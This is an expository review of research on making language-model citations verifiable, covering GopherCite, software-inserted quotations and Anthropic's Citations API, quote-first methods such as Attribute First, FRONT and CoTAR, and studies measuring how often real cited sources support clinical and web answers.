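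The masking depends on which part of the answer the model is writing. The model can use any token in the claim. After a marker opens the title, it must reproduce the title of a page in its context, and after another marker opens the quotation, the system masks tokens that would depart from the source text. The models were trained to quote, but without masking, the largest one produced perfect quotations only about 75% of the time after its first stage of training. Because the masking code was an unfinished prototype, a later stage of training also penalized the model for a wrong title or an inexact quotation.

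To improve the choice of quotations, Menick and colleagues had people judge whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. They used these judgments to train a reward model, then had the system generate many answers and keep the one the reward model scored highest. The best version gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. Raters accepted 83.5% of the answers and evidence that people had selected for the factual questions. When the system declined the roughly 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, its results on the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for those that called for an explanation.

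Exact quotation alone did little to ensure that answers were supported. On questions that called for an explanation, an earlier version of Gopher with only a prompt and masking gave plausible and supported answers 20.7% of the time. Training and selecting among 16 answers raised this to 67%.

GopherCite also writes the claim before the quotation, so it is not a quote-first system. The model has the retrieved pages in its context when it writes the claim, but it could still write the claim without using them and then pick a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not try to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the claim.

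The main warning in the GopherCite paper is that a supported answer can be false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common falsehoods, raters found 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

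The requirement to quote may have encouraged some of these errors. Few people have written that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a model that must quote a page can find little to support the true answer and plenty to support the slogan. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because it could quote an article debunking the myth. Other true statements are hard to support with any short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher, which would take a list of every president's occupation to support.

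Even so, quotations can make errors easier to notice. In *GopherCite* (2022), an article for general readers, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues compare two models' answers to a question about how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. The original Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a sentence from Wikipedia that gives only 1932 and 1980, so a reader could check the count immediately.

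### Letting software insert the words

A model doesn't have to reproduce a quotation if it can identify where the words appear in the source. Matt Yeung described a version of this idea, called Deterministic Quoting, in 2024. As Willison explains, software copies the quotations from the source documents, so the model cannot alter them, but building such a system took complicated prompts and code.

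Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now offers a similar service. *Introducing Citations on the Anthropic API* (Anthropic, 2025) presents it as a way to link answers to exact sentences and passages. The developer supplies the documents, and Anthropic's software divides plain text and PDFs into sentences, so a citation can't start mid-sentence and omit the words "do not". Developers who want different units can supply their own blocks of text. Claude writes its citations in a standard format, which the software converts into the cited text and its location, given as a character range for plain text, a page number for a PDF or a block number for custom content.

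Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for Claude's citation feature, states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In Anthropic's own tests, the feature had higher citation recall and precision than prompting did. The guarantee covers only the pointer, not whether the passage supports the claim. Claude could write that night shifts cause high blood pressure and cite the nurse study's sentence about reported high blood pressure, and the software would return a real location and an exact quotation.

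Symbolic references use the same principle for data. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave models structured records, such as the statistics of a basketball game. To report that a team scored 30 points, the model writes the name of the field that contains the score, and software replaces the name with the value. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the reader sees "undefined" instead of a value.

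In 20 game summaries from each of two models, annotators judged more than 99% of the references the models chose to be correct. A simple program instead searched the finished summaries for values from the data and linked each match to its field. It was right only 35% of the time for one model and 46% for the other. Many statistics in a game have the same value, so a matching number doesn't show which statistic the writer meant. Adding citations after writing has the same problem, because several passages can contain words that fit a claim.

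Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also used the method to test whether remembered facts interfere with supplied ones. They had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists from records, some of which contained altered details. A second step then answered questions using only the obituaries. Its answers matched the records 71.8% of the time when the obituaries were written with symbolic references and 69.1% when they were written as ordinary text. With two worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 78.6% and 79.3% respectively. If GPT-3.5 had often replaced the altered details with remembered ones, having software insert the details should have helped more. The test is imperfect because a model using symbolic references can still write other facts from memory.

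Correct values also don't guarantee a correct sentence. A model could insert "18%" from a record of the nurse study, exactly and with a clear origin, but wrongly write that night shifts raise blood pressure by 18%. In a study with 60 participants, linking numbers to their fields reduced the average time to check a summary by 20%, but people were no better at finding the errors.

### Errors that remain when the source is real

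Two studies from 2026 measured how often real sources support the claims that cite them. Nearly all the sources in the first study were accessible, and the second assessed only statements with at least one readable cited page. Their results therefore suggest what errors would remain if models stopped inventing sources, although neither study imposed any of the restrictions described above.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested research agents built on 14 models with questions from a set of 130. They used code to extract each citation and the sentences it applied to, then retrieved the cited page. They checked whether the link worked, then used a judge model to assess separately whether the page was about the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts.

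For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. GPT-5.4 shows the difference most clearly. Only one of its links failed in 2,159 checks, and 93.7% of its pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of its factual checks succeeded. Restricting it to retrieved passages could hardly have improved its links. Most of its failures came from pages that were on topic but lacked the particular facts, and readers will find these failures harder to notice than irrelevant pages.

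More searching reduced factual support. Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, the steps in which an agent runs a search or uses another tool, from two to 150. GPT-5.4's rate of factual support fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, with most of the drop before the tenth call, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links remained valid and the pages relevant. They attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model confuses facts from its many sources. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write longer reports and attempt more detailed claims, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

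The method may also understate support. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the code applied it to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage. If the citation was only for the last sentence, the others would count as failures.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above search results, have a similar problem. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for health questions in September 2026 and divided 3,474 of them into 24,060 statements. A fifth of the statements were factual claims with no citation. The researchers excluded these, along with headings, conversational text and statements they could not settle because a page was unreadable, which left 12,175. HallOumi, a model trained to check AI-generated text against sources, classified 47.1% of the remaining statements as supported by the cited pages.

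HallOumi's labels matched those of human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and it was stricter in 16 of the 19 disagreements, finding no support where the coders did. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of supported statements to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one unsupported statement, an overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

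The treatment of unreadable pages adds more uncertainty. If a statement cited several pages and one was unreadable, Agnoli and colleagues counted the statement when another page supported it but set it aside when none did. They set aside 2,618 statements this way. HallOumi's uncorrected rate would have been 39% if all of these were unsupported and 56% if all were supported.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. An overview's accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well its citations supported it. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%), although the uncited overviews tended to answer longer and more complex questions. If Gemini took its answers from the cited pages and those pages were reliable, one would expect better-supported overviews to score higher.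 Gemini may instead have relied on its training, or written the answer first and found citations for it later. The cited pages may also have been out of date or at odds with medical consensus. Comparing Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without retrieval would help distinguish these explanations.

Invented sources seem to be the smaller part of the problem. The work on reference hallucinations found that roughly 3–13% of web addresses were fabricated, whereas about 43% of the checked statements in AI Overviews lacked support even after the correction in their favor. The studies examined different systems, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a report with valid references can still contain many unsupported claims.

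A model that may cite only passages it has retrieved cannot cite invented sources, so their absence is little help in explaining why models invent them. The placeholders in *Paper Pilot* are more informative. When gpt-5.2 was allowed to leave a gap, it marked all 30 subtopics that the papers did not cover. It could evidently recognize missing evidence, so it is unlikely that it fabricated citations in the other drafts simply because it failed to notice the gaps.

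The unsupported claims persist because these restrictions mostly apply to the citation rather than the claim. GopherCite finishes its claim before any masking begins, and the model in the worked example had finished its sentence before it opened the bracket. By then, a model may have recalled a figure from training, relied on a faulty note or turned an association into a cause. The restriction can only make it attach a real source to what it has written.

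## Does choosing the evidence before writing improve support?

Unlike restricting citations, extract-then-write generation can change the claims themselves. In most experiments it improves how well the sources support the claims, though often by only a few points. The order of the steps may not be the reason, because the methods may also train the model, shorten the text it reads or give it more computation.

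### Attribute First, then Generate

Suppose a user asks whether night work is linked to high blood pressure, and the system has two invented pages. Source [1] is the study of nurses, and source [2] is a study of bus drivers. In the first step, content selection, the model copies out three spans:

1. "those on regular night shifts were 18% more likely to report high blood pressure than those on day shifts" [1]
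2. "Our data do not show that night work causes high blood pressure" [1]
3. "blood pressure did not differ between bus drivers on day and night routes" [2]

In the second step, sentence planning, it might join spans 1 and 2 and leave span 3 on its own. In the third step, it writes a sentence from each group:

Nurses on regular night shifts were 18% more likely than those on day shifts to report high blood pressure, although the study does not show that night work was the cause. A study of bus drivers found no difference.

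Spans 1 and 2 become the citation for the first sentence, so a reader can check that sentence against about 30 words instead of a whole page.

In 2024, Slobodkin and colleagues tested this method on summaries of news articles and on long answers to questions. They compared it with ALCE's method, in which the model cites whole documents by number as it writes. Both methods used Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. The table shows the version of Attribute First that people rated, which plans and writes in a single call.

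| Task | Method | Cited text per sentence | Support (automatic judge) | Support (human raters) | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ALCE | 844 tokens | 88.7% | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summaries | Attribute First | 75 tokens | 72.8% | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Long answers | ALCE | 2,153 tokens | 49.8% | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Long answers | Attribute First | 48 tokens | 89.3% | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

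Checking time fell by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers. Support rose for answers but fell for summaries. The automatic judge greatly overstated the improvement in answers, at 40 points compared with 7 for human raters. It may have missed support in citations longer than 2,000 tokens. The two measures may also have treated uncited sentences differently, and ALCE's method left 27% of its answer sentences uncited.

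Some sentences were unsupported because the chosen spans were too short. Of 109 sentences that raters found unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often elsewhere in the span's sentence or in the next one. The prompted version marks the chosen spans inside the source documents, so the model can still read the surrounding words. In the example, it might add that the researchers followed the nurses "for six years", which is true but not in the span.

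Extending every span to a full sentence raised the automatic score for summaries from 48.9% to 83.9% in one version that used a small, specially trained model. The same change raised the score of the version in the table only from 72.8% to 75.0%, so short spans do not explain most of that version's failures.

The test sets were small, with 65 sets of news articles and 45 questions. The comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing evidence first, because the two methods also differ in citation size and how they divide the work. Isolating that effect requires an ablation, which removes one part of a system and leaves the rest in place.

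### Removing the quotation step

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, ran such an ablation on FRONT, a method that trains a model to write a list of quotations, each with its passage identifier, and then an answer that cites those passages. The training data was about 8,000 answers written by ChatGPT. A second stage of training pairs a good answer with a poor one from a weaker model, both for the same quotations, and makes the good one more probable.

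The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on ALCE's three question sets. The scores are citation F1, which combines citation precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Version | Ambiguous factual questions | Questions needing explanation | Questions with many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 17.6 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Trained to write cited answers | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 |
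| Trained to quote first | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 |
| Quote-first plus second stage | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 |

Training on cited answers produced most of the improvement, while quoting first added one to five points. A larger, 13-billion-parameter model gained 0.2 to 4.7 points from quoting first. Much of the benefit of training probably came from learning to follow instructions, because the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 53.7 on the factual questions with only a prompt.

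The second stage helped more than the quotations did, which suggests that a model can quote good evidence and then write an answer the evidence doesn't support. But Huang and colleagues did not give the second-stage training to a model that answered without quoting, so some of the gain may come from learning to avoid a weaker model's mistakes, whether or not those mistakes involve the quotations.

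They also tested whether the model has to choose the quotations itself. A trained Llama model given quotations chosen by ChatGPT in its prompt scored 44.4 on questions needing explanation, closer to the 46.2 for a model that chose its own quotations than to the 41.2 for one that had none. Much of the small gain seems to come from having the quotations in view, whoever selects them. The quotations also didn't have to be perfect, since human raters judged 86% to 94% of those written by the full system to be authentic, depending on the question set.

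In *CoTAR*, Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) varied what a model wrote before its answer within a single call. Depending on the condition, the model copied relevant spans, wrote sentences summarizing how each passage answered the question, listed the relevant passages, or answered directly. The answer cited exact spans, sentences or whole passages.

With GPT-4, the best preparation depended on the kind of citation. Copying spans raised the average citation score from 77.8 to 81.9 when the answer had to cite exact spans. Summaries worked best for citing sentences, raising the score from 75.8 to 79.1. All three kinds of preparation slightly lowered the score when the answer cited whole passages. Results for Mistral 7B, a smaller model, varied between datasets. Copying spans raised its span-citation score from 68.4 to 74.8 on one dataset but lowered it from 83.0 to 82.2 on another.

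Copying spans first also made GPT-4's later quotations more accurate. The share that matched the cited passage rose from 81.2% to 89.9%, whereas writing summaries first lowered it to 69.7%. A model that has just paraphrased a passage seems more likely to quote its own paraphrase.

### Results on newer models

The models in these experiments are now very old. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran FRONT on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*. When both the retrieved documents and the model's internal knowledge contained the answer, FRONT's citations to the documents supported their sentences 72% of the time with the 8B model and 73% with the 70B model. Citations added after writing, by attaching the most similar document, did so only 31% and 24% of the time. But FRONT includes training that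 the other method lacks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quoting first.

FRONT also depended on good retrieval. When the retrieved documents lacked the answer but the model could give it without them, the share of its citations that supported their sentences fell to 55% and 47%.

Shen and colleagues learned more about causes from their own method. The model reviews the documents and its own knowledge, writes out its references, and then answers. If the documents are insufficient, it can write a reference from its own knowledge and cite it as such. The table shows citation recall with and without this procedure, and with and without training. The documents contained the answer in every case.

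| Model | Did the model already know the answer? | Neither | Procedure only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 30.5% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 25.1% | 43.6% | 22.0% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 40.2% | 59.8% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 42.8% | 40.6% | 53.8% | 60.3% |

For the smaller model, nearly all the improvement came from the procedure and training alone had almost no effect, the reverse of the pattern in FRONT. Training helped the larger model whether or not it already knew the answer, but the procedure alone helped only when it did. The results may differ from FRONT's partly because these versions of Llama 3.1 could already follow instructions before this training.

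This result supports preparing the evidence first more strongly than the ablation of FRONT does, but it has two weaknesses. The procedure combines reviewing the documents with writing out references, so either step could be responsible. The recall figures also include references that the model recited from memory, which can easily support a claim because the model writes both the reference and the claim.

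### Citing during writing or afterwards

Models can also choose their sources as they write or after they finish. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared these approaches on four datasets. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain open-ended questions, REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers that need citations, and FEVER contains factual claims to verify. For each approach, the researchers tested four kinds of method: a plain prompt, a specially trained model, retrieval, and a more elaborate retrieval-based method. Nearly all the methods used Llama 3.1 8B.

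Precision here is the share of citations that are correct. Coverage is the share of the dataset's reference citations that appear in the response. The table shows the versions with retrieval.

| Dataset | Precision, citing during writing | Precision, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing during writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 42% | 44% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16% | 10% | 58% | 78% |
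| REASONS | 27% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER | 78% | 72% | 70% | 75% |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage than citing during writing on all four datasets, but lower precision on two. The trade-off was sharpest with the more elaborate methods on FEVER, where citing during writing reached 100% precision and 27% coverage, while citing afterwards reached 83% precision and 74% coverage. Human raters found all claims supported in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

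There are two reasons to doubt this recommendation. On ALCE, citing after writing scored 100% for precision without retrieval and 44% with it, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that retrieval matters most. On FEVER, the program that cited after writing was given a finished claim and only had to find a source, so the result can't show how either approach affects what a model writes.

Other experiments support citing during writing. Huang and colleagues repeated ALCE's comparison using ChatGPT and also found much better citations when the model cited as it wrote, with a citation F1 of 71.2 against 27.1 on the factual questions.

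### Correct citations that did not inform the claim

A model can score perfectly on precision and coverage without having used its sources, because one that cites after writing can find a correct citation for something it remembered. When the memory is wrong, the claim will be false, and the model may cite whichever passage looks closest.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Ordinary measures of support cover only the second condition. An experimenter can test the third by changing the relevant information in the document, which should make the model change its statement or rely on something else. Adding irrelevant material should not move the citation.

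They tested the second prediction on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to write cited answers, by planting short phrases from its answers in other documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The figure was 55% for documents the model had already cited for something else, but this comparison had no control. Khan and Bhuyan later adapted the phrase-planting method.

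Command R+ first predicts which documents it should cite, then writes one version of its answer without citations and another with them. Its citations still changed when the wording changed, so choosing whole documents in advance doesn't tie each claim to its source.

Khan and Bhuyan found lower rates with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Planting words in a passage led the model to cite it for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

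Three search agents trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, did no better. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The agents also could not run their own searches in this test.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of their results. Citing the altered passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, because that passage contains the words.

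Changing the facts in a document tests more directly whether a model's claims come from memory. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to prefer answers that copy heavily from their sources, then tested them on documents with altered facts. Llama 3.1 8B gave the document's answer 92.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a version without this training that was prompted to use the document. Learning to copy may have made the model rely more on its source, but the training also attached correct answers to the preferred examples and incorrect ones to other examples, so it may simply have taught the model to accept what a document claims.

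### Does the order itself matter?

Quoting first makes sense in theory because a language model writes from left to right, so a quotation can influence the wording of a claim only if it comes before the claim. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found a related effect in the order of the input. Answers scored 15 points higher on a measure of overlap with the correct answer when the passages came before the question instead of after it. When the question comes first, the model processes it before seeing any passage. This result shows that order can matter when a model reads, but it doesn't test the order in which a model writes.

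A shorter context could explain part of the result for Attribute First, which cuts off each document after the last chosen span. It can't explain the gains in FRONT and CoTAR, where the models still have the full passages available when they write the answer.

The effect of training can also be separated from the effect of writing out evidence first. Huang and colleagues compared trained models with and without quotations, and Shen and colleagues tested their procedure with and without training. Both found that writing out evidence first can help by itself, although they differ on how much.

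The effect of extra computation is less clear. In CoTAR, every kind of preparation made the model write more, but some kinds lowered the citation score, so extra text alone isn't enough to improve citations. Shen and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. When the documents contained an answer the model knew, it answered more accurately than GPT-4o under the same procedure, but its citation recall was lower (51% against 59%).

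Choosing the best of several answers may help more than quoting first. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it raised ChatGPT's citation recall by 11 points. Quoting first added three points in the ablation of FRONT, which used the same questions but a different model.

Copying wording from the source may matter more for support than choosing the evidence before writing. Before training any models, Long and colleagues compared several prompts on four models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3. With one prompt, the model selected relevant sentences and arranged them into an answer. With a second, it could also add short linking phrases. With a third, it wrote an ordinary draft and revised it repeatedly until enough of the wording came from the source.

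| Prompt, with DeepSeek-V3 | Automatic support score |
|---|---|
| Answer with citations | 74.6 |
| Select sentences, then arrange them | 91.0 |
| Select sentences, then add linking phrases | 80.5 |
| Write a draft, then revise it toward the source | 88.9 |

Revising a finished draft worked nearly as well as selecting the sentences first, and better than selecting them and adding links. This suggests that how closely the model follows the source's wording matters more than when it chooses its evidence. However, revision uses extra computation, and automatic measures tend to favor copied text because it obviously agrees with its source.

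The linking phrases are a weak point. A judge model looking for distorted facts and false causal claims ranked that version last on average for DeepSeek-V3, below the ordinary citation prompt. For example, a model could correctly copy that nurses worked nights and that they reported high blood pressure, then join the two statements with "and therefore".

The main objection to the argument for quoting first is that a model may choose quotations to fit an answer it was already likely to give. In the night work example, a model that learned in training that night shifts cause high blood pressure could quote the 18% figure and leave out the statement that the data do not show causation.

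*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) provides some support for this reply. Models gave an explanation and the evidence for it in both orders, and the two sets of evidence had an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 means they were identical. If writing the evidence first made models less likely to choose it to fit a conclusion, the order would probably have made a larger difference. But models could also have chosen good evidence both times, so the result does not prove that they had settled on a conclusion in advance.

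Knowing the conclusion can improve citation scores. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles from collected evidence. A new prompt that gave the model the fact-checkers' verdict raised citation precision from 5% to 21% and recall from 14% to 30%, although the articles agreed only slightly better with the reference articles. The fact-checkers' verdict was presumably sound, but a model working toward its own false conclusion might also get better at finding passages to cite for it.

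Starting with an answer can help. *VeriCite* (2025) combines statements from an initial answer with statements from separately selected evidence. Removing either set made the final answers substantially less correct.

Testing for biased selection would require giving the model documents that contradict what it believes and checking whether it selects the contradicting passages. In a second test, researchers could change "18%" to "38%" in a selected quotation before the model writes its answer. If the model still wrote 18%, it would not be working from the quotation.

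## What happens when every claim must carry an exact quotation?

A developer can also require a quotation for every claim without asking the model to choose the quotation first. The clinical study *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026) tests this rule in detail on fourteen models. Most of them attached exact quotations to nearly all their claims, but the quotations often covered only part of the claim. The missing part was usually in text the model had read.

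### Fourteen models, the same pages

Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions from each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. Each set had one question about a fact in the subsection, one that described a patient, and one about how to discuss a decision with a patient.

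DeepSeek V4 Flash selected guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models answered from the same sections. In trials, DeepSeek picked about four sections per question and included the one the question came from 92% of the time.

The prompt specified two or three short sentences. After each claim, the model had to name a section and add "a SHORT verbatim passage" from it. If the sections contained no answer, the model had to say so.

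The prompt also required the model to write each claim as a complete sentence before adding the quotation. The experiment therefore tests compulsory quotation, not quote-first generation. The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because thirteen of the models reasoned before answering and could have picked out passages then.

### From claim to full support

Code first split each answer into sentences, and a judge model kept those that made a checkable clinical claim. Code then tested whether a citation followed each claim and whether its quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses. A judge model then compared the claim with its matching quotations. It was given the question for context, but not the guideline. It judged each claim three times, and the majority verdict counted.

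The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage.

| Model | Claims | Had a citation | Had an exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
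| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Most of GPT-4.1 mini's claims failed before the judge read any of them. The model tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where the check credited them only to the last claim. Allowing a citation to cover the three claims before it raises the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a citation from 49.6% to 83.5%, so citation placement explains part of the failure. About a third of the model's quotations also did not match the source, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better.

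With only a prompt to guide it, Claude Opus 5 copied all 1,065 of its quotations exactly from their sources. In 2022, DeepMind's GopherCite quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time without masking. Copying errors therefore seem to be a minor cause of false quotations in strong recent models, at least when the passages are short and in the context window. But a check for verbatim matches would have found nothing wrong with Claude Opus 5's answers, even though more than 60% of its claims lacked full support from its quotations.

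### What the quotations left out

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended counseling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. The accompanying quotation recommends "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia" but gives no starting week. Zhang and colleagues call the starting week an unsupported addition, meaning a point the quotation does not address.

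Quoting the whole sentence would not have helped, because the full recommendation, reprinted in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, has no starting week either. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Jones, 2025) does give week 12, but in a later section and for people who had high blood pressure in an earlier pregnancy. Claude Opus 5 may have read that section or remembered the week from training, since this is common medical advice. We can't tell which from the claim and quotation alone. If the patient had no such history, the later section would not clearly support the advice for her.

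Claude Opus 5 made 645 claims with at least one exact quotation, and 401 of them were not fully supported. The judge classified 347 of these as unsupported additions. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the quotation, for example by changing "may consider" to "should". Nine claims covered a wider population than the quotation did, and five presented an association as a cause. The other models showed the same pattern. Across all fourteen models, additions accounted for 2,725 of the 3,145 claims that were not fully supported, or 87%.

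The method can miss some overstated claims. The judge could record that a claim had widened the population only if the quotation stated the narrower one. The aspirin quotation begins at "should be counseled" and omits the sentence's subject, people with hypertension who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy. If a claim had extended the advice to every pregnant woman, the judge would have had no narrower population to compare it with. Another rule can raise the count of overstatements, because the judge had to count a claim as an overstatement when it both overstated one point and added another.

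Claim length explains a little of the difference between models. Just over half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's, and longer claims contain more details to support. But GPT-5.4 also did better on claims under 25 words, where its quotations fully supported 81%, against 59% for Claude Opus 5. If Claude Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of lengths and kept its own success rate for each length, it would have fully supported about 45% of its quoted claims instead of 38%, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4.

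Claude Opus 5 quoted slightly more text per claim than GPT-5.4, about 285 characters compared with about 260. GPT-5.4 mini quoted only about 160 characters per claim, yet 62% of its quoted claims were fully supported. The length of a quotation matters less than whether the model picks the words that cover the details in its claim.

### Evidence the model read but did not quote

Zhang and colleagues ran a recovery test to find out whether the missing details came from the guidelines. A judge model received the question, a partly supported claim with an unsupported addition, and every section the writing model had read. It had to copy passages that together supported the whole claim, or report that there were none. Code then checked that the passages were real.

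The search succeeded for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 claims of this kind. Counting them with the claims that were already fully supported raises its total from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4's total rises from 75.6% to 92.7%, so the gap between them shrinks from 38 points to less than eight.

The published counts also show what happened to the remaining claims.

| Outcome | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 mini |
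|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations gave full support | 244 | 405 | 75 |
| Search found full support in the sections read | 316 | 92 | 92 |
| Claim overstated its quotation | 54 | 24 | 10 |
| Search did not find support for the addition | 29 | 6 | 4 |
| Quotations supported no part of the claim | 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Claim had no exact quotation | 13 | 9 | 363 |
| All claims | 658 | 536 | 570 |

Most of Claude Opus 5's shortfall was therefore under-quoting. The evidence was on the page, but the model left it out of the quotation. The 37.1% figure alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the model had invented something in nearly two-thirds of its claims. Leaving aside the 54 overstatements, the claims that might be fabrications are the 29 for which the search failed and the 15 it did not cover, about 7% of the total. Some of these may have support that the judge missed or never looked for.

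The recovery test is much less conclusive for GPT-4.1 mini. The model's total rises only to 29.3%, but nobody searched for evidence behind the 363 claims that had no exact quotation, so those claims may be well supported, invented or a mixture of the two.

The main weakness of the recovery test is that it starts with a finished claim and looks for support, as a model does when it cites after the fact. If Claude Opus 5 remembered week 12 from training and the judge found it in the guideline, the claim would count as recovered. The model's memory is likely to agree with the source here, because the guidelines are prominent and repeat common medical advice. The test is therefore good evidence that few of the claims lack support, but weak evidence that the model took them from the page.

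The recovery judge may also have approved unsupported claims. Code confirmed that it had copied real passages, but no second judge or human annotator confirmed that the passages supported the claims. For example, it could have combined the general aspirin recommendation with the later advice for people with a history of high blood pressure in pregnancy, and approved a claim that neither passage supports for the patient in question.

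### Asking for a quotation that covers every point

The original prompt asked for short quotations, which may have caused some of the under-quoting. Zhang and colleagues reran all fourteen models with one instruction changed, asking for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short one.

Among claims with an exact quotation, the share that were fully supported rose for every model, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Quotations became 27% longer. Among all claims, the fully supported share rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5 did not improve by making fewer claims, since it made 667 compared with 658 before, but it may have put fewer details into each sentence.

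Some of the gain may be chance. In three runs with the original prompt, Claude Opus 5 fully supported 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% of its claims, and the comparison uses the first run. Against the three-run average, its gain is about 13 points instead of 17. Eleven of the fourteen models scored below their own average in the first run, so the overall improvement is probably a little smaller than reported.

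The share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with exact quotations fell from 36.3% to 21.1%, and the share of all its claims that were fully supported fell from 13.2% to 8.3%. Longer quotations give a weak model more to copy, but that doesn't fully explain the decline, because the model also left more claims without any citation.

For Claude Opus 5, the new instruction closed about a third of the gap between what its quotations supported and what the recovery judge found in its sections, so the request for short quotations caused part of that gap. The rest may come from difficulty finding the right passage, or from quoting only after the claim is complete. Running the same questions with the quotation first and with the claim first would show how much the order matters.

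Other work suggests that finding the passage is hard in itself. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) required two small open models to follow every claim with a document identifier and an exact evidence span. On biomedical questions, Qwen3 8B scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right spans. With constrained decoding, its span score rose to 17 but its document score fell to 43. Both models also tended to cite the documents that came first. On these questions, 82% of the citations went to the first two of five documents.

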